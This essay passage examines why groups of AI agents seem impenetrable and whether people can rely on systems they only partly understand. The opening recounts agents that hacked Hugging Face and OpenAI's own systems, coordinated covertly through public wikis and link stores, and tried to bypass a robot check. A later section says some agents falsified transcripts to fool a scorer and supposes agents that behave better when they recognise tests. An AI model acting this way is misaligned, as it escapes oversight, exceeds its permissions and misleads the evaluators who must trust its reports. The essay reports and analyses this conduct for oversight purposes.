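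On 4 September, four other researchers published a separate find in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. It describes about 18,000 posts, mostly on a little-used German wiki, in which agents shared answers to a web-research task. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's, and the researchers believe they weren't the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers could read nearly everything on the wiki, including most of the deleted pages, because the site keeps all but its shortest edits. But without the agents' reasoning, they could only offer a best guess about what had happened, and they couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, saw hints that agents had used many other undiscovered wikis.

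A third group reconstructed part of the Hugging Face attack from the outside. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, is based on almost a million public web links in which the agents had stored pieces of programs and messages. The researchers followed the links from one piece to the next and reassembled more than 80,000 items. Hugging Face confirmed that the items matched material from its own investigation. The company hadn't known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

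This is useful independent evidence, because neither OpenAI nor its model chose what these researchers could see. However, according to AGI's *I sistemi OpenAi hanno cercato aggirare il 'non sono un robot'* (2026), the data contain the programs that agents wrote but not the results of running them. For example, the researchers found attempts to download private messages from Hugging Face's staff chat, but couldn't tell from the links which attempts had succeeded. OpenAI's transcripts record results as well as commands, so they might settle some of those cases, and an investigator would learn more from both sources than from either alone.

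OpenAI hasn't finished either. According to SC Media, it has been using AI to help sort more than 7 billion log entries. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* reports that a spokesperson said in September that checking each case and notifying the outside organisations affected would take months. The three investigators studied a period that ended on 13 July, and agents broke into OpenAI's own systems over the next six days. Nobody outside the company and its advisers has yet published an account based on the transcripts from those six days, when the agents had more power to alter the record than at any time the investigators could study.

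## Why such environments feel impenetrable

In late June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew that agents were using a software store as a message board and advised that the test could continue. They seem to have thought, wrongly, that they understood the board well enough. By late July, one person could have read the board's ordinary messages in about a month, even though it had grown to a size that sounds like more than anyone could follow.

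Felt opacity is how hard a person *believes* it is to know and understand why a system produces its results. It can be higher or lower than the system's actual opacity to that person. Someone who says that no expert can understand a group of agents may be reporting only felt opacity, so the causes of that feeling matter.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism,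 and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding higher before they wrote explanations than afterwards, an effect psychologists call the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 participants in total.

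According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, one likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. An operator who has set price limits for a shop's agents every day for a year could likewise mistake knowing how to run the agents for knowing why they cut a price.

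The illusion also seems strongest when people can explain a mechanism to themselves as they watch it work. Agents that plan a product launch in plain English give an onlooker a lot to watch, even if their messages leave out what determined the launch date.

It is unclear what the fall in ratings measures. Meyers and colleagues (2023) report in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* that explaining one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things. Failing to explain a zip may therefore make people more modest in general, as well as showing them a particular gap in their knowledge. Checking an engineer's explanation of a system is a safer way to assess their understanding than asking them to rate it again.

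### Judges, recruiters and algorithms

In 2013, an American court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years, partly because an algorithm had rated him likely to reoffend. He appealed, arguing that the algorithm was proprietary, so nobody could see how it had produced his rating. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner point out in *The Human Black-Box* (2022) that judges often don't explain how they assess defendants either, but that this seems to worry people less.

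They tested one possible reason in three experiments, each with about 400 people whom they recruited online. The experiments dealt with a judge assessing a defendant's risk of reoffending, a recruiter assessing video interviews, and a radiologist diagnosing a disease from scans. In each one, the researchers randomly told participants that either a person or an algorithm did the job. Half the participants rated how well they understood the decision-making, from 1 to 7. The other half had to explain it before giving their rating. The average ratings were:

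| Job | Person, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Person, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging risk | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Recruiting | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Having to explain shrank the gap between participants' ratings of how well they understood people and algorithms from 1.39 points to 0.19 for judging risk, from 1.77 to 0.80 for recruiting, and from 1.52 to 0.33 for diagnosing. Ratings for algorithms also fell, by 0.56 to 1.21 points. Participants therefore seem to have overrated their understanding of both, but of people more, so their feeling that algorithms were hard to understand was more accurate than their feeling that they understood people.

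Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess a defendant's risk, and others that people find it very difficult. Each participant rated how well they understood a judge's or an algorithm's assessment, explained the process and then rated their understanding again. Among those told the task was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, they fell by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, each participant rated their understanding of either a radiologist or an algorithm, and some first described how they differed from that radiologist or algorithm. This greatly reduced the illusion of understanding the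 radiologist but had no clear effect for the algorithm.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge also found, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, that people think they understand how doctors decide better than they do. Neither group of researchers showed that a judge or a doctor is as opaque as a neural network. Bonezzi and colleagues measured how well members of the public thought they understood, but didn't compare this with how judges actually decide.

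Still, the results suggest that investigators of a hybrid system might pay too little attention to the people in it. In the refund example, the staff who check claims may become stricter or more lenient as their backlog grows. An investigator who thinks they know how a clerk decides may study only the agents and miss this change.

Agents that write like people may also seem less different from people. An agent that writes "I should check the returns policy first" seems more like its reader than a risk score does, so the reader may assume it reasons as they would. Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments didn't cover such agents, but if their explanation is right, people could overestimate how well they understand these agents.

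### Trained people and their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts know the limits of their own understanding. They gave data scientists a model with problems in its data and a tool for explaining the model. The model used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For 10% of the people who did, the researchers had replaced the age with 38, the average in the data, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. As a result, the model's predicted likelihood of earning more than $50,000 rose sharply at age 38.

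Each of 11 data scientists used one of two tools. The first displays a simple model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, such as age. The second, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction of a more complex model among the features. Only four participants noticed a problem with age. One who didn't said of the chart, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding one. The participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

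Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the tools' real charts, while others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. The rearranged charts made people less confident in the model but made no clear difference to how reasonable they found the explanations. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score on charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the other two kinds of chart. About two-thirds still rated the model highly on readiness for use.

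People with more experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. More confident people also tended to read the charts more accurately (the correlation was 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The study used a table of census data and short sessions, so engineers who work with one system for months may do better. But Kaur and co-authors (2024) cite several other studies in which practitioners and ordinary users misused such tools or trusted them too much. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) concluded from a field study of a multinational fashion company that giving people an interpretable algorithm may even lead to worse decisions.

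In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people felt they understood an algorithm better merely because they believed they could look up an explanation. A company that stores every message its agents send may feel better informed for the same reason, even if nobody has read them.

Reading the messages can also create false confidence, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found after mistaking "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project. If the messages had looked like random numbers, the investigators would have known at once that they didn't understand them.

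### Surprises and unknown gaps

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between how a user expects a system to behave and how it actually behaves. A surprise signals a mismatch, and it feels more mysterious when nothing visible explains it. The slow server in the SNAFUcatchers' report puzzled its engineers for this reason, but the cause was easy to understand once they found the program holding up the logs.

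A busy system can also feel much less predictable than it is, because the number of surprises grows with the number of decisions. Suppose an engineer can correctly predict 99% of an agent's refund decisions. If the agent makes 20 decisions a day, the engineer will be surprised about once every five days. If it makes 10,000, the engineer will be surprised about 100 times a day, despite understanding the agent equally well in both cases.

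Gaps in interpretability methods make these environments feel more impenetrable. When a shopping agent unexpectedly buys a sponsored watch, its developer may try to trace the decision inside the model and get no useful result for that prompt. The agent may say it chose the watch because it had the best reviews. That may be true, but the developer can't check it by rereading the explanation. An outsider who can't rerun the purchase with different reviews can't tell a correct explanation from a plausible but false one.

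People also rarely know how much they are missing. If a tool that lists a model's active features shows none, the model may have represented nothing of interest, or the tool may have missed something. Investigators can sometimes measure how much they are missing, as Wijk and colleagues did by tracing a sample of messages to the people or systems that wrote them. Without such a measurement, one person may assume the unknown part is small and another that it is vast, both without evidence.

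### Folk theories

People who can't see how an algorithm works usually guess, and researchers call these guesses *folk theories*. An essay published by EPIC, a community of ethnographers who work in industry, describes a Londoner who uses the route-planning app CityMapper. He supposes that the app has live information about trains and traffic jams, and he wonders whether a shopping centre might be paying for routes that pass its doors. The first guess seems likely and the second is only a suspicion, but he can't test either from his phone.

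Sellers in an online market are likely to have folk theories about the ranking rule. A seller who changes a title on Monday and sells more on Tuesday may credit the new title, when in fact a rival had run out of stock. A folk theory can still be useful if it predicts what happens after the next change. It does more harm when a seller spends money because of it, for example by buying advertisements in the belief that the market hides sellers who don't advertise.

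In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) describes lay explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and adds that recent work suggests formal scientists may not be so different. He thinks science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) describes how Isaac Newton was asked in the 1690s which of three outcomes with dice was the most probable. He calculated the right answer, but his explanation would have led to wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. An engineer who correctly predicts what a group of agents will do may likewise have the wrong reason, and find out only when conditions change.

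Shiffrin and colleagues also describe an *illusion of explanatory completeness*, in which people know they don't fully understand something but believe that the best experts do. A retailer may assume that the developer of its agents understands them, while the developer assumes that the company that made the underlying model does. When people learn that no one in this chain has a full explanation, the system may seem much more mysterious, although it hasn't changed.

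Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that incomplete explanations don't show that scientists generally suffer from illusions. A scientist who treats an explanation as provisional and tries to prove it wrong knows that it has limits. The same is true of an engineer who, before running a test, writes down what they expect the agents to do under new conditions. The data scientist who thought the spike at age 38 made sense had made no prediction that could fail.

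### Enchanted determinism

Some experts openly describe AI systems as mysterious. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, that "it’s still a kind of magic". Campolo and Crawford use the term *enchanted determinism* for describing such systems as magical and beyond present scientific knowledge, yet able to detect the truth about people with great accuracy.

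One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. After its 37th move in the second game, Lee said he was speechless, and a reporter wrote that machines have moments of genius. Campolo and Crawford answer that the program was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond human play. This usefully corrects the talk of genius, but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo chose that move over others. The EPIC essay notes that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen also plays by intuition that others can't follow, and that nobody urgently demands to know how his brain works.

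Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in 2018 that a neural network could identify men's sexual orientation from photographs 81% of the time and women's 71% of the time, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. They couldn't say exactly how, and suggested that faces contain more information than the human brain can interpret. Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation. The photographs came from a dating website, so the network may have responded partly to how people chose to present themselves.

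They worry mainly about responsibility. If people believe that a system is both accurate and beyond understanding, they have little basis for challenging its decisions, and its makers can respond to any harm by asking "how could we have known?" *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) makes the point more sharply, arguing that hype lets developers claim to have built something very powerful without being responsible for it. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) describes the critique as directed at claims to magic that companies use strategically to avoid legal or moral responsibility.

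Campolo and Crawford rely on examples of what researchers and journalists have said. The examples show that experts as well as marketers talk this way, but not how often such talk persuades a court or regulator to leave a company alone. Russell was also admitting ignorance specifically about why deep learning works as well as it does. Researchers should be able to admit this without anyone accusing them of protecting their employers.

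A system can be hard to understand even when its maker benefits from saying so. Kroll argues that companies often choose what they don't know, so it helps to ask which questions about a system they really can't answer. OpenAI may currently be unable to explain why one of its agents wrote a particular sentence, but it can find out, without interpreting a neural network, who approved a test, what the monitoring tool reported and who read the warning.

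### What the feeling is evidence of

When an engineer calls a group of agents impenetrable, a listener should give this less weight if engineers often say the same about systems they could explain after a week's work. Suppose they say it of 90% of the systems that nobody can explain with present methods, and of 60% of those that would take a week. A listener who thought the two possibilities equally likely should then raise the chance that nobody can explain the system from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

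If the engineer has already spent that week on it, with complete records and permission to rerun the agents, the 60% might fall to 10%. The listener's estimate should then rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same words are stronger evidence from someone who has tried and failed than from someone who has just opened the logs.

Even the second engineer's report is evidence only about the questions they tried to answer with the access and methods they had. It is good evidence that operators will have trouble with the system now, and it may identify something for researchers to study. It is weak evidence for essential opacity, because one person's failure to find an explanation does not mean nobody ever could.

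An expert who says a system is clear deserves at least as much doubt as one who says it is impenetrable. Participants in Bonezzi's and Kaur's studies claimed more understanding than they could demonstrate, so an admission of ignorance is often more believable than a claim to understand. The exception is when the speaker benefits from the system seeming impenetrable, as Facebook did when it resisted a search for personal data. A listener can test either claim by asking the expert to write down why the agents chose 3 May, predict what they would have chosen if the venue had been full that day, and then run them again with the venue full.

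## Whether one may rely on a system nobody fully understands

An engineer may have to decide whether to let the agents plan the next launch without being able to explain why they chose 3 May. Even if the weak form of the claim is true, and no expert fully understands such a group today, relying on the group could be reasonable if something other than understanding can justify trust.

### Trust based on reliability

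Durán and Formanek call a computation opaque if nobody can survey its every step, but they don't think trust requires such a survey. Their *computational reliabilism* adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. Similarly, a scientist may believe the result of a reliable simulation even if nobody can check all its steps.

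Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence for reliability. The strongest combines *verification*, which tests whether a program solves its equations correctly, with *validation*, which tests whether its results match real-world measurements. Another is *robustness analysis*, which checks whether models with different structures give the same result. A third is a method's past successes and failures. The weakest is expert judgment, because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much each source adds.

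Unlike Goldman, whose theory doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable, they expect a researcher who trusts a verification method to have reasons for trusting it. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* concludes that people with a stake in a system can't responsibly just assume that its results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

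Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and warns against relying on a high score alone. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted or wanted criminals from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, though not necessarily one related to crime. Durán counts the network as unreliable despite its score, and points out that Ptolemy's model of the planets also predicted well but was wrong about how they move.

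### When a good record goes out of date

The retailer with three refund agents can use only some of this evidence. It can't verify the scoring agent the way engineers verify a climate simulation, because no equation determines what score a claim should get. It could compare models from several developers, but agreement between the models is weaker evidence if they learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. Its best evidence will come from checking what the agents paid.

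Suppose staff investigate ten randomly chosen payments a day and find no mistakes in 30 days. The retailer can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of payments are wrong. If the supplier replaces the model, the retailer has to start counting again. After one day without mistakes, it can say only that no more than about 26% of payments are wrong, at the same confidence level, and it needs another month to get back to 1%. If the supplier updates the model every month, the retailer can never show that the error rate is much below 1%.

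The retailer could recover faster by testing each new version on 300 old claims that staff have investigated. However, old claims don't show how it will handle new ones. Durán and Formanek claim only that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, "all things being equal". In a hybrid system, the other members often change the situation. For example, once fraudsters learn which claims the agents pay, they will send more like them.

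A change can also expose a mistake that was there from the start. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira describes algorithms for diagnosing skin cancer that had learned to associate cancer with a ruler in the photograph, because rulers appeared more often beside cancerous spots. Such an algorithm could have an excellent record until a clinic began placing a ruler beside every spot it photographed.

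Agents that behave differently in tests are a more serious problem. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. Suppose a payment agent wrongly pays 5% of ordinary claims, but recognises nine tests in ten and makes no mistakes on those. Testers would measure an error rate of 0.5%. Staff can avoid this problem by checking real payments at random, if the agent can't tell which ones they will check. But these checks find mistakes only after the agent has made them, which is acceptable for small refunds but not for surgery.

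Ferreira also judges opaque processes by their results, and defends following guidance that one can't explain. A bank manager can lend successfully by following an algorithm's risk ratings, just as a child can avoid burns by obeying a parent without understanding heat. Ferreira calls this *mere conformity*, and argues that it lets people achieve things they couldn't work out for themselves. But he accepts that even a manager who is right to believe a rating can't tell when the algorithm will go wrong, how to repair it or whom to hold accountable. A good record therefore helps people predict what a system will do while conditions stay similar, but does little to help them explain its decisions or change it.

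### Markets, bureaucracies and judges

Long before language models, people relied on systems that nobody fully understood. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, points out that markets and bureaucracies also reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices and boxes on a form, and produce results that are hard to trace. Newspapers, for example, give contradictory explanations of the previous day's share prices. Danzig adds that we wouldn't need markets if we could predict how they work.

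Danzig argues that how much opacity is acceptable depends on a person's role. Drivers can use an automatic gearbox without knowing how it works. An officer deciding whether to fire at an aircraft that a machine has identified as hostile needs to know the machine's strengths and weaknesses. Regulators need to understand much more, because their job is to look for what could go wrong. Danzig thinks the people a system assesses mainly resent being misunderstood and care less about understanding the system. This seems right for a customer whose honest refund claim fails, although they also need to know why in order to contest the decision.

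The comparison suggests a way to supervise agents. An organisation trains and tests junior officials before they start, but extends their authority mostly based on how well they do the job, and can withdraw it. The retailer could likewise let its payment agent pay claims of up to $20 at first, raise the limit to $100 after a month of checks with good results, and lower it again whenever the supplier changes the model.

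The history of markets also gives reasons for caution. The United States created the Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929 and added more rules after the internet bubble and the financial crisis of 2008. People who trust an opaque market today are partly trusting auditors, disclosure rules and courts, many of which exist because the market failed without them.

Danzig warns that these controls developed over centuries and that machine intelligence will allow much less time. One update can also change every copy of an agent's model overnight, whereas a thousand clerks rarely change how they judge claims all at once. The clerks' individual errors partly cancel out, but copies of a model can all make the same error.

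Human judgment is a harder comparison. Bonezzi and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they understand judges, so demanding an explanation from an algorithm but not from a judge could be a double standard. One could remove it by asking judges to explain more, without lowering the standard for algorithms. Many courts already require written reasons. These may not be the judge's real reasons, but a higher court can check them against the evidence and the law, and lawyers can ask why they didn't apply in the next case. Ferreira notes that, at least in principle, we can discuss a decision with the person who made it, which isn't feasible with an inscrutable algorithm. A language model can discuss its decision, but for the reasons given earlier, its answers may have little to do with how it reached that decision.

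### Studying machines as biologists study animals

A biologist can learn a great deal about a bird's song without tracing every signal in its brain. In 2019, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Machine behaviour*, proposed studying algorithms in a similar way. They borrowed four questions from Nikolaas Tinbergen, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on animal behaviour. Applied to a shopping agent that prefers products in the top row, the questions would be:

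- Mechanism: what on the page triggers the choice, and how does the agent produce it?
- Development: which design decisions, training data or updates gave the agent this preference?
- Function: whom does the preference benefit, so that companies keep agents that have it?
- Evolution: which earlier models and engineering habits did it come from?

Researchers can ask these questions about a single machine, a group of machines, or a mixture of machines and people. They can test one machine under different conditions or compare several machines under the same condition. Allouah and colleagues did both by moving products around a page and comparing three models.

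This approach helps most with prediction. Repeated trials can show how often an agent picks the top row, which may not be clear from its source code even if the developer publishes it. Rahwan and colleagues add that interacting agents can behave in new ways that nobody can predict precisely. Trials also help engineers change a system by letting them test a remedy before relying on it, as Allouah and colleagues did with an instruction to ignore position.

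Experts can only partly explain an agent's choices. An experiment can show that position affects them, and a study of the agent's training may show where the preference came from. Neither reveals what happened inside the model during one customer's purchase. Rahwan and colleagues say that studying mechanisms will require further work on interpretability.

Since 2025, researchers have used similar methods on groups of agents. Anthropic's experiments gave useful estimates, but mostly for copies of one model. Shapira and colleagues found failures between agents but did not estimate how common they were.

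Questions about development have been especially difficult for outsiders because the answers are often in a developer's private training records. OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators excluded these questions. Rahwan and colleagues anticipated this obstacle in 2019, writing that outsiders can often observe only a commercial system's inputs and outputs. AI systems are also harder to study than animals because they can change overnight and their agents may have read the paper describing the experiment, as the ExploitGym agents had.

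### Six conditions for relying on partial understanding

Dykstra assumes that understanding will stay incomplete and asks how an organisation can take responsibility for the gaps. *Accountable partial understanding* has six conditions, which the table applies to the refund agents.

| Condition | What the retailer could do | Could it do this today? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | State that staff have checked the scores only for claims under $200 with customers' own photographs | Yes |
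| Inspectable evidence | Store each claim, score, model version and staff check where the agents can't alter them | Partly, because the supplier's model and the customers' agents remain closed to it |
| Assigned responsibility | Name the people who approve the payment threshold and handle complaints | Yes, within its own company |
| Visible unknowns | List what nobody has tested, such as claims written by customers' agents | Yes, for the gaps it has noticed |
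| Actionability | Let staff stop payments and reverse decisions | Partly, because staff couldn't handle all the claims themselves |
| Maintenance over time | Rerun a fixed set of old claims every night and lower the payment limit if the scores shift | Mostly, though old claims won't reveal new kinds of fraud |

Actionability is hard to achieve even though staff can stop the payment agent at once. They can check only 320 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, so without the agent the backlog would grow by 680 a day. The retailer would therefore hesitate to stop it, which makes the ability to do so little protection in an emergency. The retailer needs a fallback, such as a fixed rule that pays all claims under $20.

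In Dykstra's example, a coding agent repairs a program, writes the tests for the repair and declares them sufficient, so the evidence isn't independent. A manager who can only click "approve" on such an agent's summary becomes a *liability sink*, a person blamed for harm they could not have prevented.

Dykstra suggests two ways to test these arrangements. *Evidence linkage* is whether someone can trace each assertion behind a decision to its evidence, its assumptions and a responsible person. The retailer could pick 50 old refusals at random and count how many its staff can trace. *Invalidation latency* is how long an organisation takes to notice that its understanding no longer applies. To measure it, an auditor could change the model in a test copy of the system without telling the staff. If they took nine days to notice, a similar change in the live system would affect about 9,000 claims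 before they noticed.

Dykstra presents a framework but does not test whether organisations that meet the conditions have fewer failures. A company could meet all six and still refuse honest customers, though it should find out sooner and know who has to act. The conditions also cover only gaps that somebody has noticed, and Dykstra accepts that surprises will remain.

### When to refuse an opaque system

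Some people are owed more than evidence that a system usually works. A customer who is refused a refund can't tell from a 99% accuracy rate whether the refusal was a mistake, or what evidence would change it. Eric Loomis had far more at stake when a court based his sentence partly on an algorithm's rating. Ferreira accepts that mere conformity isn't enough where people are meant to have knowledge themselves, as in education and, some argue, in legal judgments.

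A good record is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A thousand days without one are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a daily risk as high as 0.3%, which would mean about a two-in-three chance of at least one disaster in the next year. Average performance is the wrong measure when nearly all the harm falls on one person or one day. Humphreys has argued that a single error can be serious enough to make us stop calling a system reliable, however good its average. This applies, for instance, to a program that nearly always identifies the right suspect but once picks out an innocent person.

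Ferreira's strongest reply is that refusing guidance has consequences too. Suppose an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 cancers and a transparent one finds 80. A hospital that chooses the transparent model will miss ten more cancers in every 100, and many of those patients would have preferred a diagnosis to an explanation. This is a good argument when the model's track record is sound and doctors can confirm each diagnosis with a biopsy before treating anyone.

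But Ferreira mostly compares following an opaque process with relying only on one's own understanding, and a simpler process is often available. The retailer could automatically pay every claim under $50 from customers with fewer than three refunds that year and send the rest to staff. Anyone could predict what this rule would do, explain its decisions and change it. Fraudsters could also exploit it, so it might cost more. The retailer could estimate the difference by applying the rule to last year's claims. If the difference were $300 a day, that would be roughly what the retailer pays for decisions its staff can explain, though the figure could rise as fraudsters adapted to the rule.

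Even simple parts can interact badly, as the two pricing programs did. A simpler system still needs testing, and it helps to have fewer connections between the parts as well as simpler parts.

Sometimes the right choice is to have no system at all, which is easiest to defend when a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible and nobody could intervene in time. Dykstra holds that people must decide in advance which decisions an agent may never make, rather than leave the agent to judge this while it is running. Wu and Zhang's face classifier has a different problem, which neither a longer track record nor a simpler design would fix. No court should use a program that judges people's criminality by the distance between their eyes, even though such a program would be easy to understand.
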